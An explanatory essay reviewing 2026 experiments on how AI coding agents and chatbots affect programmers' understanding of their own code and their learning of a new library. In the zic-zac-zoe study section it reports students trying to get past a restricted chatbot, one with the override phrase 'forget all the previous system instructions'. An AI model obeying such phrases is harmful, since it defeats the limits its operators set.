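Ten people are far too few to estimate averages, but the researchers could follow each of them closely, sometimes for two hours or more. Everyone except P9 got stuck at some point, and the recordings show ChatGPT's role.

P3 pasted the relevant files into ChatGPT, asked it to complete the code, and got through every part of the task this way, but the application then failed. P3 misunderstood how the registration page communicated with the rest of the code and included this mistake in the prompts, so ChatGPT based its suggestions on it. P3 never got the feature working. P3's lack of understanding hadn't been a problem while ChatGPT was producing code, but it became one when something had to be fixed.

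ChatGPT misidentified a piece of code that P11 had pasted in and recommended calling it directly. P11 did so, considered that part finished and moved on. The error showed up during testing, and P11 spent the next hour looking for its cause, asking ChatGPT about snippets and error messages without questioning the original assumption.

P10, by contrast, got correct advice from ChatGPT but misread it and changed the wrong function. When P10 reported the resulting error, ChatGPT repeated its recommendation, and after more discussion P10 saw the mistake and fixed it.

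P2 understood the system well and asked narrow questions. When registration failed with a database error, ChatGPT answered that the email address was already in the database. P2 didn't believe it, added print statements to check, and found that ChatGPT was right.

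## A coding agent compared with a snippet-only chatbot

Most participants in the Copilot and ChatGPT experiments still had to decide where a piece of code should go, whereas a coding agent does this for them. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Nishant Balepur and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game, some with an agent that edited their files and the rest with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users got more of the game working but understood their own code much less well. The drop in understanding was too large to attribute to chance, unlike in the earlier experiments, which found no clear difference.

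### Building zic-zac-zoe

The game, zic-zac-zoe, is a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Players A and B each place two symbols per turn, and the first to get five in a row horizontally or vertically, but not diagonally, wins. The students also had to centre the page and add a line of text showing whose turn it is and how the game ended. They worked in HTML, JavaScript and CSS, which sets a page's layout and colours.

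Before starting, the participants took a 12-question multiple-choice quiz about these languages, with questions such as what a particular loop prints. The researchers used the scores to measure background skill.

Twenty-seven of the students had an agent that worked much like a commercial one. A student typed a request, the agent changed the files, and the editor showed which lines it had added or removed. The student could then accept or reject the changes, edit the code by hand, try out the game in a preview, or type the next request. The agent was Aider, an open-source program that lets a language model edit code, and it used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025. The students worked in an adapted version of a browser-based editor that Balepur, Chen and colleagues (2026) built for such experiments and describe in *VibeJam*.

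The chatbot used the same model but had no access to the student's files. It could explain syntax and answer questions such as how to centre items in CSS, using generic snippets of five lines or fewer (it was instructed to give no more than three). It was supposed to refuse to write the game's logic, such as the code that detects a win, or to debug code that students pasted in. Chatbot users therefore had to write most of the game themselves. Five students tried to get round these limits, one by telling the chatbot to "forget all the previous system instructions".

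The researchers scored each game against 15 rules, such as that a player can't place a symbol on an occupied square. Six of these rules depend on the code that detects a win, including the ones about ties and about moves after the game is over. A chatbot user who understood everything else but couldn't get win detection to work would lose 40% of the points.

### Twelve questions about one's own code

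Each student then answered 12 questions about the code they had just submitted. Each of the four question types appeared once for HTML, once for CSS and once for JavaScript. A language model tailored the questions to the names and code in each student's files.

The table gives the average share of correct answers. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.

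| Type of question | What the student had to do | Agent users | Chatbot users | Effect size (d) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Pick out the functions, page features or style rules that exist in the code | 70% | 79% | 0.59 | 0.035 |
| Own code | Pick the snippet they had submitted from two that do the same thing | 59% | 96% | 1.87 | below 0.001 |
| Purpose | Say what a piece of their code is for or how it works | 63% | 86% | 0.83 | 0.004 |
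| Effect of a change | Say what would happen if one detail were different | 74% | 75% | 0.03 | 0.92 |

Averaging the four types gives about 67% for agent users and 84% for chatbot users, and the overall effect size is above 0.80.

About half of that gap comes from the questions about recognizing one's own code. Agent users did little better on these than the 50% they would have got by guessing. This is good evidence that many of them hadn't read the code closely, but weaker evidence that they didn't understand it. Someone can know how to centre a page without remembering which of two equivalent CSS settings their page uses, and a person who typed the line will probably recognize it even if they don't know why it works. Without these questions, the gap shrinks from about 17 percentage points to 11.

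The purpose questions are more convincing. One of them showed students the function that draws the board and asked for its main purpose, which was to make the board on the screen match the current state of the game. Agent users got more than a third of the purpose questions wrong, even though they could see the relevant code. Unlike the difference in recalling names, the difference between agent and chatbot users on these questions would also remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.0125.

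### No loss on the effect of a change

Agent users did about as well as chatbot users at predicting what a change to the code would do. One question was about the text that shows the state of the game. The JavaScript finds this text by its label, so if only the label in the HTML changes, the text never updates. Another question asked what would happen if a loop skipped the last row of the board.

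This is surprising, because such questions should depend most on causal knowledge, which seems the easiest kind to miss when somebody else writes the code. Qiao and colleagues found a tentative sign of this in the Copilot experiment, but the zic-zac-zoe results don't support the idea that AI assistance is especially bad for causal understanding.

The researchers offer two explanations. The questions may have been too easy, or working with an agent may still teach people how a website behaves, even if it doesn't teach them how the code works. The first explanation doesn't fit the scores very well, because both groups got about a quarter of these questions wrong and chatbot users found them harder than any other type. The second is more plausible, since agent users could see the game's behaviour in the preview, but a preview only shows how the current code behaves.

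These questions may also have tested general skill more than familiarity with one's own program. A student who knows how JavaScript finds elements on a page can work out the label question from the snippet, even if someone else wrote the code. But that is partly true of the purpose questions too, so it can't be the whole explanation. The estimate is also rough, because there were only three questions per student. The data are compatible with agent users doing anywhere from about 18 percentage points worse on these questions to 17 points better.

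### Language models as examiners

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the personalized questions, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the games by reading the code and judging one rule at a time. The researchers tried four other models as judges and chose Gemini because it had the best agreement score. Errors in the questions or scoring would matter most if they affected one group more than the other.

The researchers checked the questions for errors in several ways. For the recall questions, they checked whether the names really were present in or absent from each student's code, and 99% of the questions for chatbot users and 100% of those for agent users passed. The figures were 94% and 95% for questions about the page's features, which they had to check by hand on a sample of 60, and 98% and 100% for questions about recognizing one's own code. They also read 20 purpose and change questions from each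 group, and all 40 had the right answer marked as correct. One question for a chatbot user was about a different function from the intended one, and they found one more such case in a further 30 questions.

These checks make it unlikely that faulty questions caused the gap. In the pilot study for VibeJam, Balepur and colleagues also checked 27 generated questions by hand and found no factual errors. The five students in that pilot, who all used an agent, answered 76% of questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

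Accurate questions can still differ in difficulty. Agent users submitted an average of 125 lines of JavaScript and chatbot users 83, probably because the agent users had finished more of the game. This gave agent users more code to keep track of. The question writer also had instructions to skip questions about parts a student hadn't attempted. A chatbot user who never tried to centre the page, for example, wouldn't be asked how they had done it. Chatbot users may therefore have faced fewer questions about the parts they found hardest, while agent users had to answer questions about whatever the agent had completed.

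The researchers also considered whether a faulty game might lead to easier questions. They found that first-task scores had little effect on comprehension scores, which counts against that possibility. The difference in difficulty would also have to be very large to explain why agent users could barely recognize their own code.

### Who benefited from skill

In both groups, students who scored higher on the background quiz understood their code better. In the chatbot group, more of their game also worked. With the agent, however, students with low scores built games that passed about as many rules as those of students with high scores.

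A teacher who marked only the finished games would therefore learn something about the chatbot users' skills but little about the agent users' skills. This result is closer to the "decoupling" that Qiao and colleagues claim than anything in their own data, though it concerns skill measured beforehand rather than understanding of the finished code. A simpler explanation may be that the agent got most games nearly right, which would have made their scores too similar for background skill to predict much.

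### Adding to the game without the agent

In the extension task, students returned to their own code and added three features, this time without the agent. They had to colour the symbols red and blue, let a player win by taking all four corners, and add a button that resets the game. Only 16% of the students said they had expected to extend their code, so few can have studied it with that in mind.

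The researchers scored the result against 12 rules. After allowing for background skill, agent users scored 3.8 percentage points higher than chatbot users, or less than half a rule. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, or about two rules fewer to almost three more. So the experiment found no clear advantage for either group, but it can't rule out a fairly large one.

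The researchers conclude that agents "do not prepare users to extend their code". This is fair if it means that agent users started with a more complete game and did not end up clearly ahead. It would be wrong to conclude that they were worse at extending their code, because they did about as well as people who had written most of their code by hand, despite whatever they had failed to understand.

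### Does better code make up for weaker understanding?

The researchers attribute this result to two effects that cancelled out. The agent gave students better code to extend but left them understanding it less.

To check this, they fitted a path model, which divides the overall effect of the agent into separate routes. One route runs through the first-task score. Its size is the agent's effect on that score multiplied by the estimated effect of the score on the extension. A second route runs through comprehension in the same way, and the direct effect is whatever remains. With extension scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimates were:

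total effect = direct effect + first-task route + comprehension route

0.038 = 0.065 + 0.177 − 0.204

Better starting code improved results by about two of the 12 rules, and weaker understanding reduced them by slightly more. Both indirect effects were statistically significant, but the direct effect was not.

Some of the students' remarks fit this account. Several found the extension easier because the agent had written helpful comments, given functions clear names or divided the code into sensible parts. One student said the comments helped show where new code belonged, but that the program as a whole was much harder to follow after only a partial review.

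The scoring also helps explain why a good first game was useful. The rules about colouring the symbols fail automatically if the game can't place symbols, so a chatbot user who hadn't got that far would have had to finish part of the first task before earning any points for colours.

But the exact figures depend on assumptions that the researchers can't check with this experiment. They chose who got which assistant but not who scored well on the first task or who understood the code, and the assistant affected both. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) explains why controlling for something the treatment has changed can produce a false result.

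They imagine an experiment on whether civics classes make students more likely to vote. Suppose the classes work, mainly by raising political interest among students who were already open to politics. If a researcher then compares only students whose interest is low after the class, those who took it are the ones it failed to interest, while those who didn't take it include many it would have interested. The second group may well vote more, so the class looks harmful even though it helped.

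Similarly, suppose an agent user and a chatbot user both passed 12 of the 15 zic-zac-zoe rules. The chatbot user is probably the better programmer, because skill affected performance on the first task only for people without the agent. If the chatbot user then does better on the extension, skill may be the reason. More generally, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), comparing people with the same value of a variable that the treatment affects usually doesn't reveal a causal effect.

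The comprehension route has the same weakness. Students who are good at programming probably understand their code better and find the extension easier, so the two scores would be correlated even if understanding the code made no difference. Controlling for the background quiz reduces this problem, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't measure everything that makes someone good at building websites.

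In the model's estimates, students with better background skill tended to have higher extension scores, and nearly all of that relationship (0.514 out of 0.531) was mediated by comprehension. Skilled students may have done better because they understood their code. But the comprehension test may also have measured skill better than the quiz did, in which case the estimated effect of comprehension is partly due to skill.

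The experiment supports the total effect much better than any particular way of dividing it up. If the true effect of comprehension on the extension were half the model's estimate, and the estimate for the first-task route were right, weaker understanding would have lowered agent users' results on the extension by about 0.10 instead of 0.20. The direct effect would then be about −0.04 instead of 0.065, and the total would still be 0.038.

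The model's fit to the data can't settle this. The model has as many free parameters as relationships to explain, so it would fit any data perfectly, and the researchers therefore report no fit statistics. *That's a Lot to Process! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models* warns that even for models that can fail to fit, comparing how well they fit doesn't show which is right.

The idea that the two effects cancelled out is plausible but unproven. A follow-up experiment could test it by changing how well people understand their code without changing the code itself. Everyone would build the game with an agent, then a randomly chosen half would study and explain their code before extending it. If that half did better at the extension, weak understanding had been holding agent users back.

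### An unusually strict chatbot

Both groups had an AI assistant, so the experiment can't show whether agent users understood less than they would have without one. Chatbot users may have learned something by asking questions and doing the design themselves. In that case, some of the gap would reflect a benefit from the chatbot rather than harm from the agent.

The chatbot was also far more restricted than the ones most programmers use. In the earlier experiments, ChatGPT wrote whole functions for participants, and some participants pasted them in with little thought. A student who did that would probably score closer to the agent users than to people who had to write their own game. The large difference in comprehension is between people who had an agent write the code and people who wrote it themselves with some help on syntax.

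The restriction probably increased the agent's advantage in the first task too. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared two modes of GitHub Copilot, one that answers questions and one that acts as an agent. The 24 developers finished tasks in an unfamiliar code base 62% faster on average with the agent, but their code was not significantly more correct. They also shifted from actively collaborating to passively supervising. That might be a reason to expect weaker understanding, but the study measured productivity, workload and behaviour, not understanding.

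GPT-4.1 is well behind the models that coding agents use in late 2026. In the VibeJam pilot, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent struggled with complex, multi-step requests. One student working on zic-zac-zoe complained that it would "change somewhere unexpected or even destroy the original functions". A better agent would make fewer such mistakes, so students would probably finish more of the game. The effect on understanding is harder to predict. Students might read even less of the code if they never had to fix it, but they might also find it easier to follow if the agent stopped changing things they hadn't asked about.

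### Agent users noticed, and still preferred the agent

Chatbot users gave an average of 4.2 out of 5 to the statement that they understood how their code worked, and agent users rated their understanding lower. The ratings were reasonably accurate. Across both groups, they explained about a third of the variation in comprehension scores, and students' ratings of how easily they could extend their code explained about a fifth of the variation in extension scores. Part of this relationship may reflect the difference between the groups, since agent users had both lower ratings and lower comprehension scores. Still, the students don't seem to have assumed they understood their game because it worked. The AI-steered developers in the ChatGPT experiment had similarly low confidence in their ability to make another change.

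Knowing this didn't make them work differently. One agent user said, "I didn't have to think at all." Another rarely reviewed the agent's changes, despite believing that skipping review would be "detrimental in the long run". Agent users who accepted changes without reviewing them tended to have lower comprehension scores, but they could see no harm in the preview from skipping review.

Both agent users and chatbot users preferred the agent to the chatbot for future tasks. On the same five-point scale, chatbot users gave their highest rating, 4.1, to being able to switch between the two. They gave the agent 3.9, the chatbot they had just used 2.7, and working without AI 1.9. They hadn't used the agent in the first task, so these ratings must reflect what they had heard about agents or their experience with them elsewhere.

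## Explaining and checking code one has just produced with AI

The zic-zac-zoe experiment had no group that worked without AI, but two other experiments from 2026 compare work with and without it. In both, each participant produced one piece of code with AI and another without it, then took a test on that code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, asked 35 people to find errors planted in their code. Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, in *More Code, Less Understanding?*, asked 69 people questions about theirs. Both experiments found that participants understood their code somewhat less well when they had used AI.

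In these within-subjects studies, each person works under every condition, so chance differences in ability matter less than in the small ChatGPT experiments.

### Planting errors in working code

Oertel and colleagues recruited students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each of the three short tasks required a single method (a named block of code that does one job). One method removes the last line break from a text, another turns a percentage into a grade, and the third calculates an invoice from the customer type and order size.

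Each participant wrote one of three methods by hand, produced another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The assignment of methods to these conditions was partly random. Participants read each description before learning how they would be working, so they had little reason to skim it and rely on a chatbot.

The chatbot used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model that the researchers ran themselves, with its reasoning mode off to make it faster. It could solve all three tasks with enough context. But when given only the description of the grade calculator, it got the code wrong all ten times, so people who used it for that task usually had to do more than paste in the first answer.

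All the code then had to pass the researchers' tests. If it failed one, the participant saw the input with the expected and actual results, and went back to fix the problem. Because the handwritten and generated code both had to pass, the final test results alone would not have shown a difference between them. Participants reached passing code sooner with the chatbot, in about 15 minutes on average compared with 25 without it.

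Next, the experimenter planted four mutations in each piece of code. A mutation is a small error that someone puts into working code on purpose, to see whether a reader finds it. This simplified grade calculator contains one of a kind the researchers used:

```java
String grade = "C";
if (percent >= 90) {
    grade = "A";
}
if (percent >= 75) {
    grade = "B";
}
```

In the working version, the second `if` is an `else if`, so the program only checks for a B if the student has missed an A. Without the `else`, the program gives a student with 95% an A and then immediately replaces it with a B. The code still runs and gives the right grade to everyone below 90%. Other mutations added or subtracted one, reversed a condition, changed a plus to a minus, or swapped one value from a fixed list for another.

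Participants looked for the mutations in their handwritten code, in their generated code, and in a prepared solution to the task they hadn't done. The prepared solution had five mutations instead of four, so that participants couldn't rely on a fixed number. They had the task description and an example method call, but no AI or web search. Until this point they had believed the study was about code quality and efficiency.

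### A small loss compared with handwritten code

| Code | Mutations found | Average time spent looking | Estimated time per mutation found | Share of found mutations that participants said they remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s | 59.3% |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s | 34.3% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s | not reported |

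Together, the 35 participants found 124 of 140 mutations in their handwritten code and 112 of 140 in their generated code, a difference of about one mutation for every three people.

The researchers' main measure was the time a participant spent looking divided by the number of mutations found. The estimates in the table come from a statistical model that adjusts for the task, the order and the participant's programming skill, and limits the influence of a few very slow searches. Participants needed an estimated 22% less time per mutation in their handwritten code than in their generated code (95% confidence interval about 1% to 38% less, p = 0.043). Understanding probably did suffer when the code was generated, but the loss may have been anywhere from negligible to substantial.

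Time per mutation can make people who give up early look faster. Someone who finds two mutations and stops after a minute averages 30 seconds each, while someone who finds all four in 160 seconds averages 40. Giving up early doesn't explain this result, since participants spent longer on the generated code and found fewer of its mutations.

Participants took more than twice as long per mutation on code they had never seen as on the code they had generated with a chatbot (p < 0.001). Producing code with a chatbot therefore left them much closer to an author's understanding than to a stranger's. Part of this advantage may have come from knowing the problem rather than the code. They had spent a quarter of an hour on the task and had perhaps learned from a failed test which cases were tricky, whereas for the unseen code they had only read the description.

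The generated code itself may also have been harder to read. Eight participants said it differed from what they expected, for instance because it used functions they didn't know or was too complex. Another said human-written code was usually easier to understand and gave the unseen code as an example, but a language model had written that code too.

The experiment can't separate the difficulty of the code from the effect of not having written it. A follow-up could give both kinds of code to people who had seen neither. If they also took longer over the generated code, the difference would partly reflect the way chatbots write code. The experimenter tried to plant similar mutations in similar solutions, but had to choose them by hand for each person, so it would also help to have someone plant them without knowing which code was generated.

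### Did participants remember the code or understand it?

Someone can notice the missing `else` in the grade calculator either by tracing a score of 95% through the code and seeing that the grade comes out wrong, or by remembering that the code used to have an `else`.

Oertel and colleagues asked participants how they had found each mutation, and their answers suggested that memory was important, especially for handwritten code. On average, participants found about 3.5 of the four mutations in their handwritten code and said they had remembered the original code for about 2.1 of them. In the generated code, they found 3.2 and said they had remembered the original for about 1.1.

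That left 1.9 mutations in the handwritten code that participants hadn't identified from memory, and they found 1.4 of them. In the generated code it left 2.9, and they found 2.1, so the proportion was roughly three-quarters in both cases. By this calculation, participants were about equally good at working out what was wrong in both kinds of code, and they found more mutations in their own mainly because they remembered more of it.

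This calculation is rough because it relies on people's accounts of how they noticed the mutations, and they might have worked out some of the remembered ones anyway. But it suggests that the experiment is stronger evidence of a loss of memory than of a loss in the ability to reason about the code.

Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured recall. They counter that participants who rated their understanding of a piece of code more highly also found its mutations faster. This is weak evidence of understanding, because somebody who remembers writing every line will probably also feel that they understand it.

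A better defence is that memory and understanding overlap. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) treats comprehension as building a mental model that can support recall, reasoning or modification. On this view, remembering the code is one sign of understanding it. Suppose a programmer forgets the `else`, sees the program give an excellent student a B, and puts it in. They later remember the `else` because they know what it does. Five participants thought that their own mistakes had helped them in this way, and one said they had "already made the mistakes" and so knew what to look for.

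But someone can also remember what a line looked like without knowing why it was there. The interview question didn't distinguish between these kinds of memory. The difference matters when someone has to change the code a year later, because by then they have probably forgotten the exact wording but may still remember the reason for it. A repeat of the experiment could test participants again after several weeks, or rename and rearrange everything before planting the mutations, so that remembering how the code looked would no longer help.

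The surprise may also have mattered. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people could hand part of a task to a tool. Those who did so performed better but remembered less in an unexpected memory test. The loss almost disappeared when people knew about the test in advance, even if they had to use the tool. Programmers who expect to maintain the code a chatbot gives them might likewise remember more of it than these participants did.

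### Half of the participants noticed no difference

Before the search for mutations, participants rated how well they understood the code they had produced, on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the 33 participants with usable ratings, 18 rated their handwritten and generated code the same, 12 rated their handwritten code higher, and 3 rated their generated code higher.

Most of the ratings were 4 or 5, but each extra point was still associated with about 20% less time per mutation (p = 0.041). Nobody rated their handwritten code below 4, whereas six people rated their generated code 3 or lower.

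Many of the 18 who saw no difference may have understood both pieces about equally well, since the average difference was a third of a mutation. Several said the tasks were too small to make much difference, and they expected a bigger one in larger programs.

In the final interview, all 33 participants agreed that they generally don't understand generated code as well as code they write themselves. Their agreement is less informative than the ratings, because the researchers had already told them what the study was about.

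Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One summed up the approach as "tests pass, zap, done" and called it a problem for their future self. The screen recordings show no obvious difference in how people checked the two kinds of code. For example, 25 of the 35 participants ran the provided tests on their handwritten code, and 27 ran them on their generated code. So they didn't use the time the chatbot saved them to check the generated code more thoroughly.

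### Sixty-nine people and their own programs

Martin-Lopez and colleagues describe their experiment as a study of "code ownership", by which they mean how well people can answer questions about code they have just produced. This is a form of code comprehension. Software engineers usually use the term differently. Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka explain in *Code Ownership and Software Quality* that the owner of a file is often the person who has made the most changes to it and who takes responsibility for it.

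It also differs from feeling that the code is one's own. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* that students considered 45% of their submitted work their own if they had used ChatGPT and 81% if they hadn't.

The 69 participants were 47 computer science students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers in Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Each did one task with AI and one without, with up to 75 minutes for each. One task was to write a program from scratch and the other was to change an existing one. The professionals, for instance, wrote an application for keeping a list of gift ideas and added features to the game Snake.

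For the AI task, participants had GitHub Copilot in their editor and could use any other AI tool. They could search the web in both conditions. The researchers didn't record how people used the AI tools, so the results cover everything from asking an occasional question to delegating the whole task.

The researchers scored each program out of 100 by running it, reading the code and working through a checklist, and they gave points only for parts that worked. The median score was 35 without AI and 84 with it. In a model that adjusted for differences in tasks and experience, AI raised the score by 43 points (95% confidence interval 36 to 50). AI helped people get much more done in a limited time, as Copilot did in the experiment by Qiao and colleagues.

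After each task, participants had up to 20 minutes to answer questions about their code. They could look at the code while answering, but couldn't use AI or the web. OpenAI's o1 model wrote a separate set of questions for each person. Most people got six questions asking them to find the lines that do something, such as calculating the total duration of each game. They also got three open questions about how the program works or why they had done something a certain way. If the task was to change an existing program, the questions covered only the changes.

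The researchers read all 1,170 questions and threw out 120 that were trivial or made little sense. They then marked each answer right or wrong without knowing whether the person had used AI.

### How large was the loss?

The median participant answered every question correctly without AI and 87.5% of them with it. That amounts to one wrong answer out of eight.

Medians can exaggerate or hide a difference when most people get nearly everything right, so the researchers also modelled the chance of getting any one question right. They report an odds ratio of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.91, p = 0.016). The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so this ratio means that the odds were 42% lower in one condition than in the other, not that people gave 42% fewer right answers.

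Say a person gets 90% of the questions right without AI. The odds are 90 to 10, or 9. With AI they would be

9 × 0.58 = 5.2,

or 5.2 right answers for every wrong one. The share of right answers is then 5.2 / 6.2, or about 84%. For someone who gets only half of the questions right without AI, the same odds ratio would mean a drop from 50% to 37%.

Averaged over the actual participants, accuracy was 6 percentage points lower with AI (confidence interval about 1 to 11), or roughly one more wrong answer for every 17 questions. The true loss may be larger, because at least half of the participants made no mistakes without AI, and harder questions might have revealed more of a difference.

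Performance went up and understanding went down here, and the statistical evidence for the drop is better than in the Copilot and ChatGPT experiments. But understanding went down only as a share of what each person had produced. A programmer who completed 84% of a task and could explain 84% of the result would be able to explain about 71% of a complete solution, while one who completed 35% and could explain 90% of it would be able to explain about 32%. These figures are crude, since completeness and correct answers don't measure the same thing, but they show why someone who scores lower on their own code hasn't necessarily learned less.

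Question difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap, although the larger programs might also have led to harder questions. Two of the researchers rated the difficulty of 100 questions from 1 to 3, without knowing which condition they came from. One rater's averages were 1.34 with AI and 1.30 without it, and the other's were 1.50 and 1.48. The number of lines in a program had no significant relationship with getting an answer right.

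### Half of them started with AI

Half of the participants started with AI and half without it, unlike in the Copilot experiment by Qiao and colleagues. Completeness scores were about 9 points higher in the second session, even though participants had moved on to a different program. Practice, or getting used to the setting, can therefore improve performance noticeably. The share of correct answers hardly differed between sessions.

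The researchers also analysed the first session separately, because participants could not yet have carried anything over from another condition. The odds ratio was 0.39 (p = 0.047), which suggests a bigger loss than in the full data, but the confidence interval was very wide (0.16 to 0.99). By the second session, participants knew what sort of questions would follow, so they may have paid more attention to the AI's output. That would fit the memory experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, but the difference between the sessions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

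Participants went back to their code more often when they had used AI, switching between files a median of 44 times while answering questions, compared with 26 without AI. This was partly because they had more code to look through, but they also switched more often per line, so they seem to have remembered less about where things were. Unlike the participants who were looking for mutations, they could always look at the original code to answer a question, so memory is less likely to account for all of their wrong answers.

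### Which questions and which tasks?

The loss was statistically significant for the open questions (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.02) but not for those that asked for line numbers (0.61, p = 0.09). Both odds ratios are below 1 and their confidence intervals overlap widely, so the loss may well be the same for both kinds of question. The data therefore don't show that people who use AI can find things in their code but can't explain it. Also, not all the open questions asked why. One asked participants to describe what each part of a function does, and another asked which errors could go undetected if they deleted a particular test.

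The largest loss was in a task where master's students had to write automated tests for a program that manages a movie collection.

| | Correct answers without AI (median) | Correct answers with AI (median) | Correct answers without AI (average) | Correct answers with AI (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students, all tasks | 88% | 87% | 85% | 82% |
| Master's students, all tasks | 100% | 67% | 75% | 62% |
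| Master's students, test-writing task | 100% | 67% | 93% | 55% |

AI was also especially helpful for this task. The median student completed all of it with AI, compared with 42.5% without. Martin-Lopez and colleagues therefore warn that people may lose the most understanding where AI helps them most.

The explanation is plausible, because a student who gets a complete set of tests at once has little reason to read them. The result is also uncomfortable for anyone who relies on passing tests, since tests are only as good as someone's understanding of what they check. But it depends on just 12 students. Each did this task once, either with AI or without it, so the comparison for this task is between two very small groups of different people.

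Another result suggests that these groups differed to begin with. The same 12 students also did another task, changing an existing set of tests and fixing bugs, and those who had AI for one task did the other without it. The averages for all 13 master's students give a rough estimate of their scores on this other task. If the 12 were split evenly, those with AI answered between 63% and 79% of the questions correctly, and those without it between 53% and 70%. (The ranges allow for any score by the thirteenth student, who did different tasks.) So the large loss on the test-writing task did not recur on this one, where the students with AI, who had written tests without it, probably did at least as well as the others.

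The students who averaged 55% on the test-writing task with AI then scored 53% to 70% on the other task without it. They may have been weaker at explaining code, with or without AI. The other task may also have been harder to answer questions about, so AI may still have reduced their understanding, but it is unlikely to account for the whole drop from 93% to 55%.

The bachelor's students lost only about 3 percentage points on average. The researchers suggest that many of these students had tasks that left them few choices to make, which made it hard to write demanding questions. If that's right, the loss was small more because the test was easy than because the students understood the code well.

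The results for experienced people are the least certain. The odds ratio for the researchers and professional developers was 0.55, almost the same as for the whole sample, but there were only 22 of them. The confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 1.79, so AI may have greatly weakened their understanding of their own code or improved it.

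## Learning something new with an AI assistant

Programmers also have to learn things they can use in more than one program, such as a new library. An assistant might help by explaining the library, or it might do so much of the work that programmers have little need to learn it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who were new to a Python library. Those with an AI assistant learned less about it and weren't clearly faster. But Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students learned more about a technical topic when they could use AI.

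### Two tasks with Trio

The library was Trio, which is used for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a website. The participants had all used Python for more than a year and had tried AI coding assistants, but none had used Trio. Most were professional or freelance developers.

They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In one, they wrote a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. In the other, they wrote code that retrieves records and handles missing ones. The instructions explained the relevant parts of Trio, and everyone could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks.

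This function shows the sort of thing a newcomer to Trio has to learn:

```python
async def delayed_hello():
    trio.sleep(2)
    print("Hello")
```

The code prints "Hello" immediately, although it looks as though it waits for two seconds first. The second line only creates an object that represents the wait, and the wait doesn't happen unless the programmer puts `await` in front of it. Python warns about the mistake when the code runs, which gives a programmer who makes it a reason to find out what `await` does, while someone who pastes in a correct version may never need to.

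Afterwards, participants took a quiz without AI. It had 14 questions, worth 27 points, on seven concepts from the two tasks. In some questions, they had to find and diagnose errors; in others, they had to work out what code does or explain the ideas behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions because small syntax errors, which are easy to look up, could have affected the scores. Since the questions were about Trio rather than the participants' own programs, the quiz comes closer to measuring a skill than most earlier comprehension tests, though participants didn't have to build anything new.

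The researchers had difficulty keeping the comparison group from using AI. In the first pilot study, 35% of that group used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% did despite a warning. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

Shen did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and the paper lists an Anthropic address for both authors. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result, although the experiment used an OpenAI model.

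### Lower scores without a clear saving of time

Participants with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin describe the difference as 17%, evidently meaning percentage points, but they also give it as 4.15 of the 27 points, which would be about 15 percentage points. The effect size was fairly large at 0.738 (p = 0.010). With only 26 people in each group, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be small or very large.

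The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). All 26 people with AI completed both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 without it. If AI made no difference, all four failures would be in the same group about 11% of the time. The AI group therefore understood less without clearly performing better.

The results were different in the last pilot study, which had 20 people. The AI group finished much faster (d = 1.11, p = 0.033) but still did worse on the quiz (d = 1.7, p = 0.003). 90% of people with AI completed the tasks in time, compared with 60% without it. The recordings showed that several people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, such as formatting text, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the main study.

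The hints made the experiment a better test of learning Trio, but they also removed a problem that AI is good at solving. Programmers at work usually don't have such hints, so they might save more time with AI than the participants in the main study did. Some participants also spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions to the chatbot.

Before the experiment, six people in the group without AI and three in the AI group got full marks on a five-question test of asynchronous programming. Adjusting for participants' speed on a warm-up task barely changed the effect size, but that task involved nothing asynchronous. Still, the three extra top scorers in the group without AI can't explain much of the gap. Even if prior knowledge had raised each of their quiz scores by 30 percentage points, it would have added only about 3.5 points to their group's average.

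### Fewer mistakes to learn from

The groups differed most on the debugging questions and least on the code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, and they asked only a few questions of each type, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score.

A plausible explanation is that people without AI ran into more errors while working on the tasks, a median of three compared with one for people with AI. Twelve participants completed both tasks without any errors, and ten of them had AI. The group without AI also ran into many more errors involving Trio itself, such as forgetting `await`, and had to work out how to fix them.

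The experiment can't confirm that the errors made the difference, because people without AI also spent more time writing code. A follow-up could give everyone the same finished program, but have a randomly chosen half repair a few Trio errors in it first. If that half did better on debugging questions about other code, that would be good evidence that dealing with errors teaches the skill.

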